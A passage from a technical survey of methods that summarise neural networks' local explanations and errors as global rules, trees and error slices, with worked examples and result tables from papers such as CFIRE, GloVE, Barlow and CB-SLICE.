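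Müller and colleagues also checked whether the rules name the same features as the local explanations. For each new input on which the rules and the network agreed, they computed the share of features in the applicable rule that the input's own explanation marked as important. The average share was at least 0.70 on every dataset and reached 0.99 on one. The share isn't always 1 because an input can fall inside a box that CFIRE drew from the explanations of other inputs.

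Agreement also depended on the explainer. With LIME, which fits a small linear model around each input, average agreement was above 0.7 on only six datasets and fell to 0.31 on one. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, the paper's text reports values always above 0.7, but its table gives 0.49 for one dataset.

This measure is lenient in two ways. It doesn't penalise omissions, so a rule that tests only one of ten important features gets a perfect score. It also counts a feature as important if it makes at least 1% of the total contribution, and in a dataset with four features, most of them probably do. The high scores therefore show that the rules rarely name a feature that is negligible in the local explanation, but not that they include the features that mattered most.

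### Keeping a few local models

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a handful of the local explanations unchanged and discards the rest, whereas all the methods so far produce new explanations. It requires local explanations that can make predictions, such as linear models fitted around single inputs. It relies on the fact that a model fitted around one input often works nearly as well for many others.

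ExplainReduce first computes how far each local model is from the network's output on each input. It then adds models one at a time. One version of the method maximises coverage, which here means

the share of inputs x for which the smallest error |gᵢ(x) − f(x)| among the kept models gᵢ is at most ε

where f(x) is the network's output and ε is a tolerance. (The absolute difference stands for whichever error measure suits the task.) Suppose model A is within tolerance on 50 of 100 inputs, B on 45 and C on 30. If B shares 40 of its inputs with A, and C shares none, then the method picks A and C, which together cover 80. B would have added only five. This greedy choice always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for the same number of models. Other versions minimise the average error or balance the two aims.

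On several of the 12 datasets, five models chosen this way matched or beat the full set of 500 on new inputs. Seppäläinen and colleagues call the average error "fidelity", so lower values are better. In one test with simulated particle collisions, they reduced 500 local models of a random forest to four. The forest classified jets of particles as coming from quarks or gluons. The four models agreed with known physics; for example, wide jets were a sign of gluons.

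The comparison with a single global linear model is less clear. On Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the global model had a lower error on new inputs than even the full set of local models. But it was within tolerance on only about 60% of inputs, while the local models covered more inputs and had a lower error on the training inputs.

Part of the explanation is probably how ExplainReduce assigns models to inputs. It counts an input as covered if any of the kept models fits, but finding out which one fits requires the network's output. For a new input, it uses the model assigned to the nearest training input, which may not fit the new input. Unlike a tree, ExplainReduce has no tests that define where each model applies, and Seppäläinen and colleagues say its main limitation is that it ignores how the inputs are distributed. But each kept model is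 a real local explanation of at least one input, unlike an average.

### Rules for a language model that judges text

Developers increasingly use language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) summarises such a judge in rules about concepts. Its local explanations list the concepts that support a verdict and those that count against it. For example, one judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation gave this verdict *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

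A second language model proposes these concepts and may make them up. To check them, LIME identifies the words that most affected the judge's verdict, and a third language model deletes any concept those words don't support. The judge's output therefore constrains the explanation, although two other models interpret it.

The merging method, GloVE, builds a graph of all the concepts and links those that appeared together in a local rule. It repeatedly groups similar concepts, such as several kinds of violent language, and has a language model suggest common labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE picks the label that the most concepts imply and merges only those concepts into it. The links are kept, so the final rules still have a "because" and a "despite".

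Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. When they removed the check on labels, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell on six of seven datasets, and on one it fell from 99% to zero. With the check, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of inputs in the main test. GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words, matched it on 22% to 71%. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five of the seven datasets and GloVE on one. However, GELPE's F-scores on three of them were between 0.08 and 0.28, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for GloVE, so GELPE must often have missed one of the two verdicts.

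Some of the highest figures come from datasets made up almost entirely of harmful requests, where a rule that labeled every request harmful would also score well. XSTest is a harder test because it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of XSTest inputs and LlamaGuard on 60%.

In a study with 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules correctly predicted 60% of the judge's verdicts, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could only have detected a large one. Participants still rated GloVE's rules as more useful.

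### Rules from explanations with a guarantee

The local explanations so far are estimates. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) instead starts from local explanations that provably suffice for the prediction. It covers a simple type of graph classifier, which labels each item in a network of linked items. One of the datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and the classifier predicts each paper's topic from the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away.

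The classifier's score is a weighted sum, so each occurrence of a word adds a known amount δ to the predicted topic's lead over a rival topic. A set S of word occurrences is sufficient if, for every rival,

(sum of δ inside S) + (sum of the negative δ outside S) ≥ 0.

This is the worst case, in which every helpful word outside S disappears and every harmful one stays. The method starts with all the words, tries removing each in turn, and keeps only the necessary ones.

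Suppose there is one rival, and four words add 3, 2, 1 and −1.5 to the lead. Without the first word, the worst case is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the method drops that word. Dropping the second as well would leave −0.5, so the method keeps it. It then drops the third, which leaves 0.5, and the fourth, because the worst case already includes it. The explanation is the single word that adds 2. If the method had tried to drop that word first, the explanation would have been the word that adds 3. A minimal explanation can therefore leave out the largest contribution. The guarantee also covers only removing words, not adding new ones.

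To generalise, Cavalcante and Rocha replace each specific paper with its distance from the paper being classified, so "the word 'neuron' in paper 1,204" becomes "the word 'neuron' in some paper one link away". They then use these statements as the tests in a decision tree of at most 12 levels, fitted to the classifier's outputs. On Cora, the tree matched the classifier on 90.7% of test papers with 77 rules. LogicXGNN, which starts from whole neighbourhoods of linked items, reached 78.6% with 318 rules, though it was developed and tested mainly for classifying whole graphs. The ten broadest of the tree's 77 rules covered 79.8% of the papers.

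Cavalcante and Rocha state that the guarantee does not carry over to these rules. A local explanation on Cora typically contains 32 word occurrences in specific papers, whereas a global rule has about eight conditions and doesn't specify which papers the words are in. Two papers can therefore satisfy the same rule and still get different topics from the classifier. This must happen for some of the 9.3% of test papers that the rules get wrong, unless every rule that makes an error is wrong for all the papers it covers.

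Applying a rule to a new paper requires computing that paper's explanation first, which requires knowing which topic the classifier predicts. The explanation consists of words that favoured that topic, so the tree receives strong hints about the answer. This probably makes a fidelity as high as 90.7% easier to reach than it is for a tree that sees only the paper's words.

### What each method keeps and loses

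| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN and soft decision trees | The network's outputs | A tree | Nothing local, since no local explanations enter |
| GIRP | Contributions and input values | A tree with average contributions | Differences within each group |
| Sushil and colleagues | Signs of gradient-weighted words | If-then rules for each topic | Sizes of contributions, and all but 1,000 words |
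| GLocalX, by Setzu and colleagues | Local rules | A short list of broader or narrower rules | Conditions found in only one of two joined rules, and rules with low fidelity |
| CEGA | Features that often matter together | Rules linking feature values to classes | Combinations of more than three features, by default |
| CFIRE, by Müller and colleagues | Sets of important features | Boxes for each class | Sizes and signs of contributions, and rare combinations |
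| ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen and colleagues | Local models that can predict | A few of those models | All the other local models |
| GloVE, by Gajcin and colleagues | Concepts for and against each verdict | "Because" and "despite" rules | The specific concepts behind each merged label |
| Cavalcante and Rocha | Minimal sufficient sets of words | A tree of rules about words and distances | Which linked paper a word came from, and the guarantee |

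## Trees and rules that describe where a model fails

The summaries so far imitate a network's outputs or its reasons. To describe its failures, an analyst fits an error tree, or a set of rules, to a record of its mistakes. For a network h and an input x with true label y, the record is

E(x) = 0 if h(x) = y, and 1 if h(x) ≠ y.

Three quantities describe a group C of inputs within the full set S:

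- error rate: ER(C) = number of errors in C / number of inputs in C
- base error rate: BER = ER(S)
- error coverage: EC(C) = number of errors in C / number of errors in S

In the bird example, the group with a beak and no visible wings has an error rate of 30%, compared with a base error rate of 10%. The group contains 9 of the network's 20 errors, so its error coverage is 45%. If we use the rule to predict that the network fails on every photograph in the group, its precision is the group's error rate, 30%.

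A high error rate and a high error coverage are hard to get together. A group made of one mislabelled photograph has an error rate of 100% but an error coverage of only 5%, while the full set has an error coverage of 100% and an error rate no higher than the base. The two are linked by

ER(C) / BER = EC(C) / coverage of C.

Here 15% of the photographs contain 45% of the errors, so their error rate is three times the overall error rate. An *error slice* is a group that someone can describe and whose error rate is above the overall rate.

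### One tree for everything, or one per topic

Pandora, a method from *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), fits such trees to a program that writes captions for photographs. The program's visual detector lists words that apply to the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000. Its language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns those words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the one that best matches the photograph. Crowd workers looked at 1,000 photographs and judged whether each caption would be a satisfactory description for a visually impaired person. They accepted 57.8% of the captions, and the rest count as failures.

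Pandora's trees use two kinds of features. A *content view* uses the objects and activities in the photograph to describe when the program fails. A *component view* uses the quality or confidence of each part's output to describe how it fails. Both can draw on corrections by crowd workers or on the program's own signals. One content tree covers photographs in which the detector found baseball-related words. The caption was usually wrong if the detector also reported a kite, and usually fine if it reported no kite and fewer than 12 objects. Signals like this can expose false detections, such as the detector reporting a cat in 20% of all the photographs when only 3.8% contained one.

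Nushi and colleagues then compared a single tree for the whole dataset with separate trees for 30 topics, such as kitchens or tennis. They found the topics by clustering the photographs according to the objects in them. The table shows how often the trees correctly predicted whether workers would accept a caption, on photographs not used to fit the trees.

| Features | One generic tree | One tree per topic |
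|---|---|---|
| Content, from crowd workers | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Content, from the program's signals | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Components, from crowd workers | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Components, from the program's signals | 67.8% | 78.0% |

Always predicting "satisfactory" would be right for 57.8% of captions, so the generic content trees learned very little. Individual workers agreed with the majority verdict 84.1% of the time, so 78% seems respectable.

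Topic trees do better partly because the informative words change with the topic. The ten most informative content features for tennis photographs overlapped little with the ten for the whole dataset. The gains are smaller for the component views, which may be because a low confidence score from the detector means much the same thing in any photograph.

Some of the improvement, however, comes from sorting into topics, not from the trees. For the ten topics with published results from crowd data, always giving the topic's more common verdict would be right 71% of the time on average, while the content trees were right 81% of the time. For the train photographs, workers accepted 77.4% of the captions and the tree was right on 77.5%, so it added almost nothing. The average topic has only about 33 photographs, so the figures for individual topics are rough.

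### Features from a second network

Content views need a person or a detector to name what is in each photograph. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) removed that step in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. Their method, Barlow, takes its features from a *robust* network, one trained on images that an algorithm has altered, within a limit, to cause as much error as possible. Features in such networks are easier for people to recognise. If an algorithm changes a photograph to strengthen one of them, a visible pattern appears, such as a buckle or the limbs of a monkey.

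Barlow analyses one class at a time:

1. It gathers either all the images whose true label is the class, to study the ones the network missed, or all the images that the network assigned to the class, to study false alarms.
2. It runs the robust network on these images and records the activations in the layer just before the output. Each activation is a feature.
3. It keeps the 20 features with the highest *mutual information* with failure, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about whether the network fails. (The measure has limits, which matter for any claim about causes.)
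4. It fits a tree with at most three levels of tests to predict failure.
5. It reports the leaves whose error rate exceeds the base by a chosen margin and whose error coverage exceeds a chosen minimum. The experiments used 10 percentage points and 20%.

The network under study can be an ordinary one. The features then describe the photographs, and the network may not use them at all.

### Scoring a tree that never predicts failure

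The usual scores for a classifier don't help in judging such a tree. Singla and colleagues give an example with a base error rate of 0.2 and a leaf with an error rate of 0.454. These rates would fit, for example, a set of 1,000 images with 200 errors, in which one leaf has 100 errors in 220 images and the other has 100 in 780. Both leaves have error rates below one half, so a tree used as a classifier would predict "no error" for every image. It would be right 80% of the time, the same as with no tree, and would catch none of the errors. But the tree is still useful to an engineer because it identifies a group of images with more than twice the base error rate.

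Barlow therefore uses the *average leaf error rate*, or ALER, which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

ALER(T) = ∑ ER(C) × EC(C), summed over the leaves C of the tree T.

Each leaf in the example holds half of the errors, so ALER = 0.454 × 0.5 + 0.128 × 0.5 = 0.291. This is the expected error rate of the leaf that contains a randomly chosen error of the network. Because the weights add up to 1, at least one leaf must have an error rate as high as the ALER.

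If the tests carried no information about failure, every leaf would have the base error rate and ALER would equal BER. Singla and colleagues therefore score a tree by the difference, here 0.091. With a little algebra, the difference turns out to be the variance of the leaf error rates across the images, divided by BER:

(0.22 × 0.2545² + 0.78 × 0.0718²) / 0.2 ≈ 0.091.

Splitting a leaf therefore can never lower the ALER on the images used to fit the tree, and a tree with one image per leaf would score a perfect 1. Singla and colleagues report that trees with three levels scored higher than trees with one, but on those images the deeper trees would score higher even if their extra tests were picking up noise.

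### Purses without buckles

One of Barlow's trees describes the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs labelled "purse". Its single test uses a feature that responds to buckles. The table shows a leaf from this tree and three other leaves for the same network. People named the features after looking at the visualisations, and the last column is calculated from the other figures using the formula above.

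| Images | Condition | Base error rate | Error rate in leaf | Error coverage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "purse" | Little or no buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% | 47% |
| Labelled "tiger cat" | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% | 25% |
| Labelled "baseball" | Little or no stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% | 34% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" | No dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 30% |

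Nearly half of the purse photographs lack a clear buckle, and these photographs account for 64% of the errors. The network misclassifies 42% of them, compared with about 21% of the remaining purse photographs. Predicting failure whenever the buckle is missing would therefore be wrong 58% of the time. Singla and colleagues say explicitly that the rules are not meant to predict failure. They are meant to help engineers decide where to look, and a rule can be useful for that even if the network classifies most of the photographs it covers correctly.

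The baseball rule predicts successes much better than failures. The model still recognises 70% of baseballs without clear stitching, but it misses only about 0.5% of those with clear stitching, which account for 3% of the errors. Only the tiger cat rule comes close to predicting individual failures.

These figures are for ImageNet's training photographs, which Singla and colleagues chose because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Error rates on new photographs could differ. Not every class has rules this strong. With one test per tree, the most important leaf met both of Barlow's thresholds for 59.6% of the 1,000 classes when the images were grouped by true label, and for 21.1% when they were grouped by prediction. With three levels of tests, these figures rose to 90.0% and 64.9%.

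### Can people use the rules?

A leaf defined by "feature 1456 is below 0.3641" is useful only if someone can tell that feature 1456 represents a buckle. Singla and colleagues tested this with 312 crowd workers, who described 1,200 features from three displays: the images that activate the feature most, heat maps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. Nearly every feature was shown to five workers. For more than 800 features, average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3. Workers named the heat maps as most useful in 43% of answers, the altered images in 18%, and both in 32%.

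Workers can find a feature easy to describe and still describe it incorrectly, though. They rated one feature from the class "scuba diver" as easy, but their descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like", and an automatic measure of similarity between the short descriptions was zero.

The other study had 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour with Barlow. They inspected two-level trees for two classes, one picked because crowd workers had found its features easy and one picked at random. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and 10 could do so for both. The others struggled with features that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how a feature's appearance related to its strength. Participants spotted suspicious features, including one for seat belts that seemed to detect hair. Most proposed collecting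 more varied training images. Practitioners found the rules plausible and suggestive, but the study doesn't show that the rules lead to better networks, because it had no comparison group that worked without Barlow and nobody carried out the proposed fixes.

### Rules for errors in answering questions

Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, did carry out some fixes. They studied ViLBERT, which answers questions about images, and RoBERTa, a language model that they tested on common-sense questions. Their features for each question were its words, the words of the correct answer, and broader categories for each word, so that "apple" counts as an edible fruit. For images, they added the objects found by a detector and the words of an automatic caption.

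They fitted sets of rules instead of trees, using a learner that looks for rules with an error rate of at least 60%. After each round, they removed the errors that the new rules covered, selected features again and repeated the search. Finally, they discarded any rule that fell below 60% on a held-out tenth of the data.

Because of the threshold, the model is wrong on more than half of the questions that match each rule. ViLBERT was wrong on 90.7% of "what time" questions about images with a clock, and on 82.7% of "what" questions that mention a letter. RoBERTa was wrong on 70% of questions whose answer mentioned an American state. Requiring a high error rate lowers coverage, as expected from the formula at the start. The 81 rules for RoBERTa covered 60.8% of its errors, but the 404 rules for ViLBERT covered only 14.1%. Unlike a tree, a set of rules can leave most errors undescribed. Gao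 and colleagues accept the lower coverage because the decision trees they tried did not reach very high precision.

A few of the rules concern the scoring rather than the model. ViLBERT did badly on questions that begin with "where", partly because the scoring requires an exact match. When asked where an apple was, it answered "table", but the expected answer was "on desk". An error tree or rule set describes where outputs and labels disagree, and either the output or the label can be wrong.

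To test whether the rules were useful, Gao and colleagues picked 40 that concerned reading text in images and sent the questions matching them to a system built for reading text. This raised ViLBERT's overall accuracy from 69.64% to 69.82%. The rules matched only 3.86% of test questions, so the gain could not have been large. For RoBERTa, they turned 11 rules into a list of weak topics and trained the model further on Wikipedia passages about those topics, and its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.45%. The rules identified real weaknesses, but these were much harder to repair than to find.

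The same idea appeared in software engineering. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) cites a 2021 conference paper by Cito and colleagues, *Explaining mispredictions of machine learning models using rule induction*.

### Exact rules and the network's errors

An alternative is to reproduce the network's outputs so closely that the summary makes the same errors. Surrogates fitted to data are often weakest at reproducing these errors, because they learn the broad pattern in the network's outputs and many errors depart from that pattern.

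Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, avoid sampling by deriving rules from the network's weights. They illustrate this with a tiny network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units, each of which replaces negative values with zero. After simplification, with each word standing for 1 if it applies and 0 if not, the units compute

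n₁ = max(0, 3·red + medium + big − 3)
n₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero. For a yellow tomato, both units give 0, the total is −1 and the answer is "not ripe". For a small red tomato, both units again give 0. For a medium or big red one, both give 1 and the total is 1. The network is therefore identical to two rules: red and medium means ripe, and red and big means ripe. NN2Rules carries out this kind of case analysis layer by layer for larger networks whose inputs are all categories.

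Lal and Mithal measured fidelity separately on the test inputs that the network got wrong. They compared the full list of rules, a shortened list without the rules that no training input satisfies, and a simple version of TREPAN, the surrogate tree from 1996.

| Dataset | Tree, all inputs | Tree, errors only | Short list, errors only | Rules in full list | Rules in short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
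| Adult Income | 94.9% | 85.5% | 98.2% | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 87.5% | 53.1% | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 182 | 163 |

The full list has 100% fidelity everywhere by construction. In every dataset, the surrogate tree has lower fidelity on the network's errors than on all inputs, and on Cars it is much lower. A summary with 95% fidelity overall can therefore fail on most of the inputs that matter for debugging.

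On the Nursery dataset, dropping 38 of the 280 rules left overall fidelity at 98.5%, but fidelity on the network's errors fell to 53.1%. No training input had ever satisfied those 38 rules, so a method that learns from the training data would have had no basis for including them. Yet they determined the network's output on almost half of the test inputs it got wrong.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TREPAN because Lal and Mithal's version leaves out the inputs that the original generates, with which it might have found some of the missing rules. The percentages for Cars are also consistent with only 13 errors, and those for Nursery with 32, so a single input can change them a lot.

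Reproducing the Adult Income network exactly takes 12,802 rules, even though it has only nine neurons in its hidden layers. Memorising every positive training example as a separate rule would take 1,793. Part of the length comes from the algorithm, which always tests features in the same order and so breaks single rules into several. The list is still too long to read from start to finish, so its practical use is to look up the rule that applied to a particular mistake. It contains no information about which outputs are wrong.

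### Slices tied to the concepts a model uses

The features Barlow finds, such as buckles, come from a different network than the one that fails, so the failing network may never have used them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by studying *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of named concepts for an image, such as "medium size" or "lake", and compute the label from those predictions alone. The cause of a wrong label must therefore show up in the predicted concepts or in the step from concepts to label.

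CB-SLICE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, works with the images that the model gets wrong. It begins by setting each concept by hand to absent or present and measuring the effect on the label. If ĉ is the predicted probability that a concept is present, its score is

T = (1 − ĉ) · D(labels with the concept absent, original labels) + ĉ · D(labels with the concept present, original labels)

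where D measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class. It then clusters the errors by their values for those concepts, and favours clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted values. To explain a cluster, it repeats the interventions and lists the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs there.

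A confident mistake about an important concept can get a low score. If the model is almost certain that a concept is present, setting it to "present" changes hardly anything, and the formula gives almost no weight to setting it to "absent".

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on datasets with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. *Precision@10* is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice that belong to the known group. *Purity* in the table is the same share for the whole slice. The figures are for models that learned concepts and labels together, and the rival in each cell is whichever of five other methods did best.

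| Dataset | Known weak groups | Precision@10, CB-SLICE (best rival) | Purity, CB-SLICE (best rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 (0.62) | 0.76 (0.25) |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 (0.64) | 0.66 (0.53) |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 (0.86) | 0.86 (0.72) |
| MNIST-Sum | Two 1s not coloured red, two 2s | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.95 (0.56) |

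Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE does better because it clusters only misclassified images. This probably gave it an advantage on purity regardless of how well it clusters, because weak groups are more common among errors than in the full data. Even a random sample of errors would score higher on purity than a random sample of all images.

The explanations are more specific than "land birds on water". In one slice, the model misclassified land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background can't fully explain these errors, because the model classified roughly 80% of land birds on water correctly. In another slice, the model classified the right-hand digit, a handwritten 3, as a 2 and output a sum of 5 instead of 6.

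In some slices, the model predicts every concept correctly. For example, it recognised two 1s that weren't red but still gave the wrong sum, because only 10% of the pairs of 1s in the data weren't red. These cases contradict the paper's premise that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions. They also show why it is useful to separate the two steps, since the fix for a misread 3 is more examples of that digit, while the fix for a rare combination is more examples of that combination.

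A slice made only of errors always has an error rate of 100%, so it does not show how often the model fails under the slice's conditions. Measuring that requires counting the correctly classified images that meet the same conditions, which Barlow's trees do automatically. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model and a complete set of labelled concepts. Someone with an ordinary network would have to train a new model and explain that model's errors instead, much as the rationale tree explains a retrained network.

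### Language models and image generators

Language models answer such varied questions that a fixed list of features rarely fits. *EvalTree* (2025) builds a tree from descriptions instead. A language model describes the capability that each question in a benchmark tests. An embedding model turns these descriptions into lists of numbers, and clustering repeatedly divides the full benchmark into smaller groups of questions. A language model then names each group by summarising the capabilities below it. EvalTree measures how well the model under study performs at every node only after the tree is built.

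The tree is therefore built without using the model's errors. This makes the nodes easy to read and lets the same tree serve many models, but a weakness that spans several of the named capabilities would be spread over many nodes. Barlow instead chooses its tests based on the errors, so somebody has to work out afterwards what the tests mean.

People can also help to define the groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which examples an annotator should check for membership of a slice, or group of examples. The examples were online comments from a toxicity dataset, represented by the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The best strategies selected the comments that the current slice detector classified with the least confidence. For the slice of comments marked "disagree", a small neural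 network identified members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, out of 12,504 available. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is, because a detector that always predicts "no" is highly accurate when the slice is rare. The experiments measured how well the detector recognised predefined groups, but not whether Llama made more mistakes on them.

An analyst can test a text-to-image model without a dataset of inputs, because any prompt can be an input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to search for failures systematically in *Failure Atlas*. They combined 758 things, such as "dog", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "jumping", which gives about 7.36 million possible prompts. For each prompt they tried, they generated 25 images and used a model that reads both images and text to check whether each image matched the prompt. A prompt counts as an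 error slice if fewer than 80% of its images match.

The method searches a tree that starts with single objects and adds one attribute per level. If "dog" fails, it skips "jumping dog" and every other extension, on the assumption that adding attributes only makes a prompt harder. This keeps the descriptions as short as possible and leaves far fewer prompts to test. The assumption has exceptions. According to the paper, "a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry".

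| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tried | Error slices | SDXL Turbo: tried | Error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing only | 758 | 162 (21.3%) | 758 | 91 (12.0%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84.1%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72.0%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44.0%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37.3%) |

SDXL Turbo fails on a smaller share of prompts at every level but has more error slices in total, about 440,000 compared with 247,000. The search only tries longer combinations whose shorter versions succeeded, so a model that succeeds on more short prompts is tested on more long ones. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals. This pruning also explains why the share of failures falls at the last level.

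As with the purses, the model may fail on only some of the images in an error slice. A prompt counts as an error slice even if 19 of its 25 images are correct, in which case predicting an error for every image would be wrong 76% of the time. By chance, something that the model draws correctly 85% of the time would still fall below the threshold in about one test out of six. Any mistakes by the model that checks the images add to this uncertainty, so the hundreds of thousands of slices are better read as candidates for inspection than as established weaknesses.

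## What these summaries assume about which features matter

Condensing many explanations or errors into one tree or rule set requires leaving out some information. Zhang and colleagues mask weak filters, CFIRE ignores rare combinations of features, and Barlow keeps only 20 features before fitting a tree. These shortcuts rely on assumptions about which features matter, and each assumption fails for some networks.

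### Small contributions can be dropped

Zhang's mask α and CFIRE's 1% cut-off are both based on the assumption that small contributions can be ignored, but many of them together can decide an output. Suppose a network labels a message "spam" if its score is above zero. A hundred words each add 0.04 to the score and one word subtracts 3, so the score is 1 and the label is "spam". The absolute values of the contributions total 7, so each of the hundred words accounts for about 0.6% of the total and the other word for 43%. A 1% cut-off would therefore leave only the word that opposed the label.

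The risk grows with the number of features. In a table with four columns, features that are each at or below 1% can together make up at most 3% of the total. In the widest table that Müller and colleagues used to test CFIRE, which has 57 columns, they could make up as much as 56%.

The best reply is to judge the dropped features together. In the spam example, they add 4 to a score that is only 1 above the threshold, so leaving them out would change the label. Zhang makes a similar check when choosing the mask, but the constant b can hide what the dropped filters add, as with the feet filter in the earlier example.

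A feature can matter even when its contribution is zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Suppose a network estimates risk from blood pressure alone, and its estimate for one patient is 30%, the same as its average over all patients. The Shapley value of blood pressure is the difference between those two numbers, so it is zero, yet a slightly higher reading might double the estimate.

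### What matters often matters most

These methods all favour common patterns. CFIRE and CEGA look for features that are often important together, ExplainReduce can select models by coverage, and Barlow requires a minimum error coverage.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays carry a hospital's watermark, and the network labels all 100 "disease" because of it. A rule learner that only considers patterns found in at least 5% of all inputs will miss the watermark, which appears in only 1%. CFIRE instead counts within each predicted class, so if the network labels 1,000 X-rays "disease", the watermark appears in 10% of them and would meet the 5% threshold.

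Barlow's minimum error coverage can exclude a small group of images that the model always gets wrong. For example, a class with 1,000 images and 100 errors might include ten watermarked images that are all errors. Their error rate is 100%, but their error coverage is 10%, below the 20% minimum used in Barlow's experiments.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a model that combines many decision trees to predict the risk of death from 79 facts about each of 14,407 people. Many medical tests had little importance on average but a very large effect on the prediction for a few people, and these rare effects always raised the predicted risk. Averages hide rare effects in neural networks too. To keep them visible, Lundberg and colleagues plot a dot for a test's effect on each person's prediction instead of a bar for its average effect.

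A good reason to use a frequency threshold is that it filters out flukes. If the base error rate is 10%, a network will get three unrelated inputs all wrong about one time in a thousand. An analyst who checks thousands of features that each occur in three inputs should therefore expect to find several that seem to always cause failure.

### Contributions can be averaged

Zhang's shared weights and GIRP's trees both depend on averages. Suppose a network's score is 8 if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, so the average score is 4. The Shapley values divide the difference between an input's score and that average equally between A and B.

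| A | B | Score | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Present | Absent | 8 | +2 | +2 |
| Absent | Present | 8 | +2 | +2 |
| Present | Present | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A and B each have an average contribution of 0, even though together they determine the score completely. Splitting the inputs by whether A is present doesn't help, because A's average contribution is 0 in both halves. So nothing in these averages would lead GIRP to test A or B.

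Averaging the sizes instead gives 2 for each feature, which shows that both matter. But a feature that adds 2 to every score has the same average size, so the average doesn't show the direction of the effect. Plotting every contribution, as Lundberg and colleagues do, shows both size and direction. Grouping the inputs before averaging also helps, and the objective that guides Zhang's merges discourages merging photographs with opposing weights.

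### Features can be ranked one at a time

Now suppose that the network fails whenever exactly one of A and B is present, and never otherwise. The error rate is 50% with A and 50% without it, and the same is true of B. Each feature alone has zero mutual information with failure, but the two together predict it perfectly. Barlow would therefore discard both before fitting its tree. Nushi and colleagues also use mutual information to rank features in Pandora and to choose the tests in its trees, so Pandora has the same problem.

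This pattern can still be missed when the features are not balanced so exactly, as is probably the case for most real features. If A and B are each present 60% of the time, the error rate is 40% with A and 60% without it. A alone then provides about 0.03 bits of information about failure, compared with almost 1 bit for the pair, so many less useful features could outrank it. Testing all pairs would find the pattern, but 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs.

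A better reply is to rank features by their contributions to the error. Shapley values take combinations into account, so neither feature has a contribution of zero in any row of the table. Lundberg and colleagues computed such contributions for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but its start was clearly visible in the contribution of the "room 6" feature to the error.

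### A feature means the same in every input

A global rule uses one description of a feature for every input it covers. This can fail when the feature responds to different things in different images, as Barlow's "scuba diver" feature seemed to. It can also fail when the same measurement has different effects. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raises the predicted risk by different amounts at different ages, which a rule with a single blood pressure threshold would not capture. High blood pressure that starts early raises the predicted risk more.

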